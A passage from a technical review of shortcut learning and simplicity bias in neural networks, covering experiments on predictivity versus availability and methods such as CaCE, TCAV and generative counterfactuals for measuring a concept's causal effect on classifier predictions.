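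Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, connected such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. Earlier work had mostly treated this tendency as an advantage, because simple functions often generalise well. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, needs four.

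Researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 slab features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, they shuffled its values across examples, which broke its correlation with the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes. The slab features were not too hard to learn, since networks trained without the linear feature learned them perfectly.

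Experiments with images gave the same result. Shah and colleagues combined pictures from two standard collections, always pairing a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks classified these pairs by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In a further test on artificial data, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, which suggests that they had memorised many of the training examples for which the simple feature indicated the wrong class.

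Shah and colleagues called the bias "extreme", which seems fair for the networks' outputs but may not describe everything the networks had learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit and vehicle images and uses spectral analysis to rank the components of trained networks. With only the top-ranked components, the networks do generally respond to the vehicle. A network can therefore learn something about a feature even when that feature has no visible effect on its full output.

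Counting straight pieces is only one way to define simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several others, such as the number of parameters a model needs to learn a feature, how slowly the feature varies across inputs, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. These measures probably agree in most cases, but researchers have not settled on one.

### Separating predictivity from availability

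The early experiments compared features that differed in kind, such as colour and shape, so they could not show how much predictivity it takes to make up for a given difference in availability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could set the two separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s:

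z_c = μ_c·y + noise, z_s = μ_s·y + noise.

Both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. Their correlation is σ, so an example whose core feature is unusually high for its class tends to have an unusually high shortcut too. The sign of each feature predicts the label, and the feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that this prediction is correct. Predictivity depends only on the mean μ: ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

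The model never receives z_c and z_s directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c·z_c·w_c + α_s·z_s·w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification, and a larger α makes the feature take up more of the input. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through a random network with one or more layers before adding it to the input. A model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither change destroys information about the label, so the best possible classifier makes the same predictions however available each feature is.

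To measure reliance, they ran each trained model on a grid of 900 inputs covering the combinations of low and high values of both features. This is an intervention, because it breaks the features' correlation with each other. With predictions Ŷ of +1 or −1, their measure is equivalent to

reliance = |average of Ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of Ŷ·sign(z_c)|.

A model's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. The subtraction is needed because the optimal classifier may use the shortcut too.

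### How much reliance on a shortcut is correct

Suppose that the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and their noise has a correlation of 0.6. The class means are then μ_c = 1.28 and μ_s = 1.04. For normal distributions like these, the optimal classifier is linear, and its weights are

core: (μ_c − σμ_s)/(1 − σ²) = (1.28 − 0.62)/0.64 = 1.03

shortcut: (μ_s − σμ_c)/(1 − σ²) = (1.04 − 0.77)/0.64 = 0.42.

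The classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. If z_c is 1 and z_s is −2, the score is 1.03 − 0.84 = 0.19, and the classifier predicts the class indicated by the core feature. If z_s is −3 instead, the score is −0.23, and it predicts the class indicated by the shortcut. This is the right decision on the training distribution, because a shortcut signal that strong outweighs a moderate core signal.

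The benefit is small, however. The optimal classifier is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, because the correlated noise makes much of the shortcut's information repeat the core feature's. Without that correlation, the weights would be nearly equal, at 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut. With the correlation, the shortcut's weight would fall to zero if its predictivity dropped to about 0.78, even though the shortcut alone would still be right far more often than chance.

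On the grid, the optimal classifier in this example has a reliance of about −0.67. A model that depended equally on the two features would have a reliance of 0, and therefore a shortcut bias of 0.67. By this measure, a model can be biased towards the shortcut even if it relies on it no more than on the core feature. A model with zero bias is not necessarily robust, because even the optimal classifier for the training data would become less accurate if the shortcut stopped predicting the label after deployment.

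### What increased the bias

Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,200 examples and kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature was amplified more. When the shortcut was less predictive, the networks could still rely on it more than on the core feature if it was amplified enough. Changing the noise correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 did not alter this pattern. Nesting had a similar effect, as networks favoured the feature that passed through fewer random layers.

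The network's design also affected the bias. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with a nonlinear activation function, the operation applied to each neuron's weighted sum, had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks without one. This was true of both functions tested, tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero). One hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce the bias, while linear models had relatively little.

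Differences in the data and the loss probably explain why this linear result differs from the one in the previous section, where linear models relied heavily on a large shortcut. Puli and colleagues' inputs included noise that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions, and cross-entropy favoured small coefficients. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only two underlying features, so a linear model had nothing to memorise with. They also trained with squared error, whose best linear solution does not depend on the features' scale. They therefore found that nonlinearity adds a bias of its own, but linear models can still rely on large shortcuts under other conditions.

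In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also treat the activation function as a source of simplicity bias. They used an automatic search to find better activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the search returned functions almost identical to ReLU and a smooth variant of it. For several other tasks, it found functions that favour more complex solutions and perform better. A preference for simple solutions can thus suit image classification on average and still lead to shortcuts in particular datasets.

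Hermann and colleagues turned each pair of hidden numbers into a picture of a circle and a square. The shortcut set the circle's colour and the core feature set the square's. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and varied the circle's area. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

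They checked this explanation on the Waterbirds images by building training sets in which the type of bird was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. The networks classified more of these birds correctly when the background was made less available by enlarging the birds, removing parts of the background or turning it greyscale. The same pattern appeared when they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is good evidence that a feature's area and colour affect how much a network relies on it in realistic images, although nobody can calculate the amplification of a real background as they can for an artificial feature.

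### The neural tangent kernel account

The experiments do not explain why nonlinearity should produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues look for an explanation in the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how strongly a training step on one example, x′, changes the network's output on another, x. If the kernel is large for two photographs of birds on water, training on one strongly changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians can use it to describe the whole course of training.

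The description uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A pattern with an eigenvalue ten times as large therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn.

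Hermann and colleagues calculated the eigenfunctions for a network with one hidden layer and asked how the learned function would respond to a small change in each feature's amplification. They took a larger response as a sign that the network relies more on that feature. For a linear network, the responses to the two features are always equal. For a ReLU network, the difference between the responses has the same sign as

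α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network therefore relies more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. With the means in the worked example, the network relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature (1.28/1.04).

This formula describes the trade-off between predictivity and availability, but it gives only the direction of the bias. The responses first differ in the ninth derivative, which is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in practice. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their mean. Under that assumption, nearly every example falls on the correct side of both features, so both are almost perfectly predictive.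 In the experiments, by contrast, the shortcut was wrong in at least 10% of examples.

### Shortcuts as large clusters

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of tight classes by treating the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land, whose examples can vary. When a spurious correlation is strong, most examples are in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. For a linear network, they prove that directions pointing towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

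They also prove that these directions can keep a larger influence after training has finished. For a simple case, suppose that 90% of the examples lie in two opposite clusters along one direction, one for each class, and the other 10% lie in two opposite clusters along a perpendicular direction. Let every cluster be at distance 1 from the centre, with variance V in each direction. The eigenvalues are V + 0.9 and V + 0.1, and the final weights of the two directions are

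0.9/(V + 0.9) and 0.1/(V + 0.1).

If V is 0.1, the network learns the majority's direction five times as fast and ends with weights of 0.9 and 0.5. If V is 0.001, both weights end at about 1, so the size of the clusters hardly affects the final weights. The majority's advantage therefore lasts because of variation within clusters. Lim and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small ReLU network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

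This result helps show that cross-entropy's preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues show that as the penalty on large outputs grows, the relative weights in a linear network approach those produced by the squared error, and the squared error still favours the majority's direction. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' finding that controlling margins improves worst-group accuracy but doesn't bring it up to the usual accuracy. But the weights above belong to the best linear function for the training distribution, so Hermann and colleagues' measure would count at least some of this reliance as correct, and the two papers are partly explaining different things.

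Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in real data. Let g be a list that assigns +1 or −1 to each example according to some labelling, and let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. Availability is then

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is high when the labelling matches patterns that the network learns quickly. In a test with handwritten digits that had a small patch in one corner as the shortcut, availability rised with the size of the patch, in line with the experiments on pixel area.

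For Waterbirds and CelebA, the true labels were compared with a "shortcut labelling" derived from the trained network's predictions. On Waterbirds, this labelling counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is one and is also on water. The shortcut labelling had higher availability on average, but the evidence is weak. With cross-entropy, the average difference on Waterbirds was 0.015, and the reported spread across five runs was 0.045. The difference was much clearer for artificially coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the labelling comes from a network's predictions and the kernel, taken from a network during training, partly reflects what the network has already learned.

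Two further experiments show that a feature's availability can vary. In one, networks learned to tell cats from dogs using images in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. For a network with random initial weights, the shortcut labelling, based on colour, was more available than the true labels early and late in training. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true labels were more available throughout, and the network relied on them more.

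In the other experiment, Lim and colleagues varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label, and the shortcut's availability rose with the correlation. Hermann and colleagues could set amplification and predictivity independently, but this result suggests that the two tend to rise together in ordinary data. The cluster model would explain this, because a stronger correlation puts more examples in the clusters where the shortcut and the label agree. A strongly correlated shortcut would then be more useful for predicting the label, and the network would also learn it sooner.

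A network can learn one feature sooner but end up relying more on another. Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from random weights. The network began by classifying every bird as a landbird, which is correct for 78% of the training examples. The background labelling had a lower availability than the true labels, yet the network's final predictions matched the background more closely than they matched the birds. This may be because of the background's higher predictivity, since it agreed with the label in 95% of the training examples.

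### The amount of data and the type of network

The balance between predictivity and availability also depends on how many examples the model has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples when they already have the inputs. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels, which takes L bits, and then correct its errors, which takes an average of c bits per label. The total is

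L + N·c.

A complex, accurate rule has a larger L and a smaller c than a simple, less accurate one. The complex rule gives the shorter message once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in c.

Comparing description lengths gives a rough idea of why the network trained on Hermann and Lampinen's binary digits relied on the easy feature. Encoding each label takes 0.72 bits with the easy feature, which is right 80% of the time, and 0.47 bits with the hard feature, which is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the hard feature shortens the encoding of the labels by about 65 bits, so using it shortens the total description only if the XOR rule takes less than 65 extra bits to describe. In Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, the digit already predicts the label perfectly, so also using the vehicle would not shorten the encoding, even with more data of the same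 kind.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a colour and a small watermark, both correlated with the label. They estimated each rule's L by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative and adding up the extra errors the networks made before learning it. They then predicted the number of examples at which a network would switch from one feature to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. However, the real switches were gradual, while the theory allows only one feature at a time. Because L is estimated from how quickly networks learn each feature, the theory also predicts which feature they will use without explaining why some features are easier to learn.

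More data did not always help networks use the core feature, the shape of the digit. It first moved them from colour to shape, but where the watermark was more predictive than the shape and harder to learn, still more data moved them from shape to the watermark. With a moderate amount of data, the same simplicity bias that leads networks to use easy shortcuts had kept them from using this complex one.

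The theory assumes that training finds the best rule for the available data, but whether it does depends on the network and on how long it is trained. Paren compared fully connected networks with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parity features. A parity feature tells whether an unknown half of a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. The Transformers handled random errors better than the fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. Architecture alone may not explain these differences, because the Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with a different learning rate and regularisation.

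With a fixed number of training steps, more varied data could even hurt the Transformers. They reliably learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples that they saw many times, but failed on anything longer than 10 bits when every example was new. They couldn't fit the training data either, so the problem wasn't overfitting. More examples had made learning too slow for the number of steps allowed. When Paren increased the number of steps along with the data, the Transformers learned longer strings from larger datasets.

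In another experiment, each input combined five short features that predicted the label correctly 60% of the time with one longer feature that always did. Given 8,000 examples, fully connected networks and Transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the reliable feature once it was 10 bits or longer. Training on new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible, improved the fully connected networks, but the Transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 steps.

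## Measuring the causal effect of a concept on a prediction

Which features a classifier uses depends on its data, architecture and training, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular model relies on a particular concept has to measure it. Goyal and colleagues compare the model's average output when an intervention puts the concept into every image with its average output when an intervention takes the concept out. For an image I, a classifier f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as

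CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

The output f(I) is the probability that the classifier assigns to one class, so an effect of 0.3 means that adding the concept raises this probability by 30 percentage points on average. Medical researchers use the same formula for the average effect of a treatment.

A simpler measure, which needs no intervention, is the conditional difference,

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

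One way to estimate a concept's effect is to compare a classifier's predictions on images that happen to contain the concept with its predictions on those that don't, but confounding can distort the estimate. In an example from *CausaLM* (2020), texts with positive adjectives may also be more likely to mention a certain politician.

### The coloured bars

To compare the two measures, Goyal and colleagues made images that each contain one bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. They trained small networks to classify the bars by orientation. Because a program can recolour a bar without changing anything else, they could calculate the true effect of colour by running a network on every test image and on its recoloured copy.

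Suppose half the bars are horizontal and half are vertical, and that 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red. The rest are green. Then 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green bars. A perfect classifier that ignores colour gives "horizontal" a probability of 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, so its average output is 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green bars. The conditional difference is therefore 0.2, even though recolouring a bar would never change the output and so colour has no causal effect. The network that Goyal and colleagues trained on such data had a conditional difference of 0.213 and a causal effect of 0.000.

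When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the causal effect was 0.585 and the conditional difference was 1.000. The network relied heavily on colour, but someone who looked only at the conditional difference might conclude that colour determined every prediction. We can learn very little about these networks from the conditional difference. Across the four versions of the data that Goyal and colleagues tested, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have had conditional differences of 0.20, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64. The trained networks had similar values of 0.21, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.70, even though their true effects ranged from 0 to 0.585.

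The conditional difference can also hide a real effect. For example, a classifier might start from 0.8 for horizontal bars and 0.2 for vertical ones, then add 0.1 if the bar is red and subtract 0.1 if it is green. The causal effect of red rather than green is 0.2. But if there are equally many horizontal and vertical bars, and a third of the horizontal bars and two thirds of the vertical ones are red, the average output is 0.5 for both colours, so the conditional difference is zero.

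Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting the same cut-out object onto them at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two scenes because the scenes are easy to confuse. With random pairs of scenes, the classifier could often tell the two apart without the object, and its predictions did not depend on it. When the object was in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its effect on the "bathroom" probability was 0.611, and the conditional difference was 0.741. When it was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, the effect was 0.077 and the conditional difference was 0.150.

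### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is a popular method that measures a concept's importance without editing any images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the procedure, which for stripes and zebras works as follows:

1. Collect images that show stripes and a set of random images.
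2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, a, at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra image, calculate how the network's "zebra" score, h, would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h(a)·v.
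5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Moving the activations along v is an intervention, and S correctly describes its effect on the score, but v may not represent the concept alone. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for colour and one for orientation, and the network's score for "horizontal" depends only on orientation. The gradient ∇h is then (0, 1). If red bars are mostly horizontal in the images used to find the "red" vector, the linear classifier may give a direction such as (0.995, 0.1), which is nearly all colour but tilts slightly towards "horizontal". Then S is 0.1 for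 every image. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so this small tilt gives colour a score of 1, the highest possible. The significance test does not catch the error, because the correlation tilts the vector the same way in every repetition.

This probably explains the results on the coloured bars. TCAV gave colour a score of 0.766 when 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones were red, and 1.0 when the shares were 90% and 10%. The causal effect was zero in both cases. The baseline for a TCAV score is 0.5 rather than 0, so the first error is smaller than it looks, but the second is as large as it can be. The scores also did not reflect the size of real effects. In the bathroom and shower images, TCAV gave the object a score of 1.000 in four versions of the data, while the object's true effect ranged from 0.226 to 0.611.

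TCAV can also produce false positives when concepts are uncorrelated. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a network on bars whose colour was independent of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, apparently without using colour, but colour was still significant under TCAV in two of its three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, and the TCAV score counts only their signs. Goyal and colleagues had reported that TCAV gave the right answer for balanced colours, so the result seems to vary with the network or the details of the test. Been Kim, first author of the TCAV paper, co-authored both critiques. Schrouff and colleagues propose following the output along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and averaging the contributions of the concept's direction instead of counting signs. With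 this change, colour was no longer significant.

A network can also store correlated concepts in overlapping directions. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In one dataset every combination was equally likely, and in another only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles in both networks, and to red in the second. But the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red. High accuracy does not fully rule this out, because red could raise the network's score for the class on images it would classify correctly anyway. Recolouring the triangles would have tested this directly.

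The choice of test images can also distort measures of a concept's importance. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found this with a skin-cancer classifier in *ICON decomposition*. They kept the network fixed and added a picture of a microscope lens, which it had never seen in training, to more and more of the melanoma test images. A linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to the activations) assigned the lens more importance as its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Two scores based on concept activation vectors were high throughout and changed erratically. The researchers' own method estimates each concept's share of the variation in the activations after accounting for the other concepts and the label. Its estimate for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. They treat zero as the right answer because the network could not have learned the lens as a shortcut.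 However, a network can react to something it has never seen, so only comparing its outputs with and without the lens would show that the lens has no effect.

TCAV did well in a test by Kim and colleagues. They trained four networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees, and used accuracy on images without captions to judge whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these judgements. But to find the caption vectors, they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the examples of "cab" captions contained no recognisable cabs. This removed the kind of correlation that causes problems in the other studies. Ordinary photographs of a concept can still contain such correlations.

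### Estimating the effect with a generative model

For most concepts, no program can make a perfect edit, so Goyal and colleagues estimate the causal effect with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder network that turns z back into an image. (Strictly, the encoder produces a distribution from which z is drawn at random.) Their VAE also receives the class label and the concept label, so a user can change the concept while keeping z and the class the same.

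The class label is there to control confounding. Suppose a VAE learned from bars that were nearly all red when horizontal and green when vertical. If it received only the colour label, a request for a red bar might well produce a horizontal one, and the estimate would then include the effect of orientation. Supplying the class label keeps orientation fixed, but other properties correlated with colour could still change when colour does, unless the labels or z hold them fixed. Goyal and colleagues therefore have to assume that such hidden confounding doesn't matter much.

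The VAE gives two estimates of the concept's effect. The decoder-only estimate draws z at random, generates one image with the concept and one without it, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many draws. The encoder-based estimate uses the encoder to find z for a real image, uses the decoder to generate a version with the concept label reversed, and compares the classifier's outputs for the real and generated images. Unlike the first, it can estimate the effect for particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

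The table compares both estimates with the true effect. For the bars, the concept is the color red, and the two percentages are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red. For the scenes, the concept is the pasted object, and the percentages are the shares of bathroom and shower images that contain it.

| Images | Share with the concept | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-based | Conditional difference | TCAV |
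|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.711 | 1.000 |
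| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.741 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The decoder-only estimate was within 0.07 of the true effect in every row. The encoder-based estimate was just as good for the scenes, but for the bars it was only about half the true effect in two rows and almost zero in the last. An auditor who relied on that last estimate, 0.041, would have cleared a network whose output changed by 0.395 on average when the colour changed.

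One possible reason is that the encoder's input includes the bar's colour, which may be stored in z. The decoder can then reproduce the old colour even when it is given the label for the new one. The encoder-based method also compares a real image with a generated one, so any blurring affects only the generated image and could bias the estimate in either direction. In the decoder-only method both images are generated, so the effects of their shared flaws on the classifier's output partly cancel.

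Goyal and colleagues also trained VAEs on the scenes to generate the classifier's intermediate activations instead of pixels, which is easier because there are fewer values to generate. With these VAEs, the decoder-only estimates were up to 0.10 too low and the encoder-based estimates were up to 0.21 too low.

When the true effect is unknown, they suggest two diagnostic tests. The first estimates a label's effect on the classifier's output for that label, such as the effect of a bicycle on the "bicycle" probability. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, this effect should be large, and a small estimate suggests that the generator does not depict the label properly. The second adds a meaningless concept to a random half of the images and estimates its effect, which should be close to zero. Failing either test is a strong sign that the estimates are wrong, but wrong estimates can pass both.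 The second test cannot detect a method that underestimates every effect, and a generator that draws orientation well but colour badly could pass the first test on the bars while missing most of the effect of colour.

Newer generators produce far more realistic images than these VAEs, but they can still change attributes that should stay fixed. Diffusion models commonly use guidance, a setting that makes the image follow the requested attributes more closely. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) points out that guidance normally strengthens all the attributes at once. Changing one attribute can therefore exaggerate several others, and a classifier may respond to any of them. The paper proposes grouping the attributes by their causal role and guiding the changed and unchanged ones separately.

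### Changing one concept at a time

Even with a perfect generator, researchers must decide what to keep the same when they change a concept. Goyal and colleagues' definition keeps everything else fixed, which is awkward when one concept influences another. For example, age turns hair grey, so when a generator makes a brown-haired man look older to measure the effect of age on a face classifier, it is unclear whether his hair should stay brown.

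*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) argues that a valid counterfactual face requires a structural causal model of the attributes as well as an image generator. The causal model determines which other attributes should change along with the chosen one, and the generator produces the image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a classifier trained to predict whether people are attractive showed a bias with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace. Such findings depend on the assumed causal model and the quality of the generated images.

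Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to text in *LIBERTy*. They wrote structural causal models for three tasks: screening job applicants, detecting diseases from patients' descriptions and predicting violence against nurses. The causal model sets the value of each concept, and a language model then writes a text from those values, a given template and details about an invented author. To intervene, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have the language model rewrite the text with the same template and author.

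In their model of job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Suppose being male raises the chance of long experience by 0.2, and long experience raises a classifier's output by 0.3, while the classifier ignores gender itself. The effect is 0 if only the stated gender changes, but averages 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if experience also changes as a result. Both figures are correct. The first shows whether the classifier responds to mentions of gender, and the second shows how differently it would treat men and women in a world like the causal model.

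People can also make the edits by hand. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what they conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise while leaving the rest alone. The difference between a model's outputs for two versions of the same review is the individual causal concept effect, and the average of these differences estimates CaCE. Other workers confirmed that 99% of the edits made the intended change, but it is harder to ensure that nothing else changed. For example, one review said "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant", and the edit changed this to "an extremely loud restaurant", which added noise but also removed the mention of the hotel.

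Readers also rated every version from one to five stars, so Abraham and colleagues could compare how the model and the readers responded to each change. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model they had trained on reviews, by an average of 1.90 stars, and raised the readers' rating by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues describe the model's effects as well aligned with the real ones, which is accurate for food and noise but overstates the match for service.

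They then tested whether explanation methods could predict the individual effects without seeing the edited reviews. Few could beat a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired combination of opinions and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. TCAV and the conditional difference both did worse. But the comparison was unequal, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect of the review, while TCAV received no information about which change to predict.

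### Averages and cancellation

CaCE is an average, so it depends on which inputs are included. For example, a network might judge a bar's orientation by its shape when the image is sharp and by its colour when the image is blurred. Recolouring the bar then has an effect of 0 on sharp images and 1 on blurred ones. If 5% of the test images are blurred, the average effect is 0.05, but for a user whose poor camera blurs 50% of images, it is 0.5. Goyal and colleagues leave the choice of population open and recommend using the images whose predictions one wants to explain. For a spurious correlation, these are often the images the model will receive after deployment, and an effect measured on the training data may underestimate or overestimate the effect on them.

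A concept with more than two values has more than one effect. In the restaurant reviews, changing bad food to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars, but changing bad food to no mention of food raised it by only 1.00.

The most serious problem with the average is that opposite effects cancel. A sentiment classifier might respond favourably to the word "quiet" in reviews of hotels and unfavourably in reviews of nightclubs. If adding the word raises the output by 0.4 for half the reviews and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half, then

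CaCE = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 0,

which is the same as for a classifier that ignores the word. Looking at single inputs, or changing them by degrees, would reveal the difference. A summary measure can reveal it too if it takes the absolute value of each individual effect before averaging. If x₁ and x₀ are the versions of an input with and without the concept, the average of |f(x₁) − f(x₀)| is 0.4 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

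The order of these two steps matters. Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute" causal concept effect, but they average over the inputs before taking the absolute value. This stops the change from bad to good food from cancelling the change from good to bad, but the effect of "quiet" would still be zero. Toker and colleagues also average first when they rank concepts by importance. For their separate measure of sensitivity, they add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities for each example, then average over the examples. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one class to another therefore counts as 0.2, and the maximum is 2.

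By this measure, changing a nurse's gender in the violence data had an effect of 1.19 on the predictions of a DeBERTa model trained for the task and 0.59 on those of GPT-4o, which was not. In the causal model, the effect on the true outcome was 1.27. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately made models such as GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic concepts. But GPT-4o was not trained on data from this artificial world, so there was no reason to expect its predictions to match the effects specified in the causal model. It was also the most sensitive of the five models tested to a nurse's race, at 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48.

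One disadvantage of averaging absolute effects is that errors no longer cancel. If a generator's flaws randomly raise or lower a classifier's output by 0.1, they hardly affect CaCE when there are many images, but the average absolute effect will be 0.1 even if the classifier does not use the concept. Another disadvantage is that absolute effects require two matched versions of each input, whereas CaCE can be estimated from two separate groups if inputs receive the concept at random. To judge how much of an absolute effect is error, researchers can use the same generator to measure the average absolute effect of the meaningless concept from Goyal and colleagues' second diagnostic test. This is roughly the value the method would give for a concept that the model does not use.

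## Editing inputs to explain individual predictions

A concept's average effect on a classifier over many inputs may not explain the prediction for any one of them. The concept may be hidden in a particular image, or other features may outweigh it. Suppose that grey hair always lowers a network's score for "young" by 2. For a face that would otherwise score 1, grey hair reduces the probability of "young" from 0.73 to 0.27, which changes the prediction. For a face that would otherwise score 6, it reduces the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, so the prediction stays the same.

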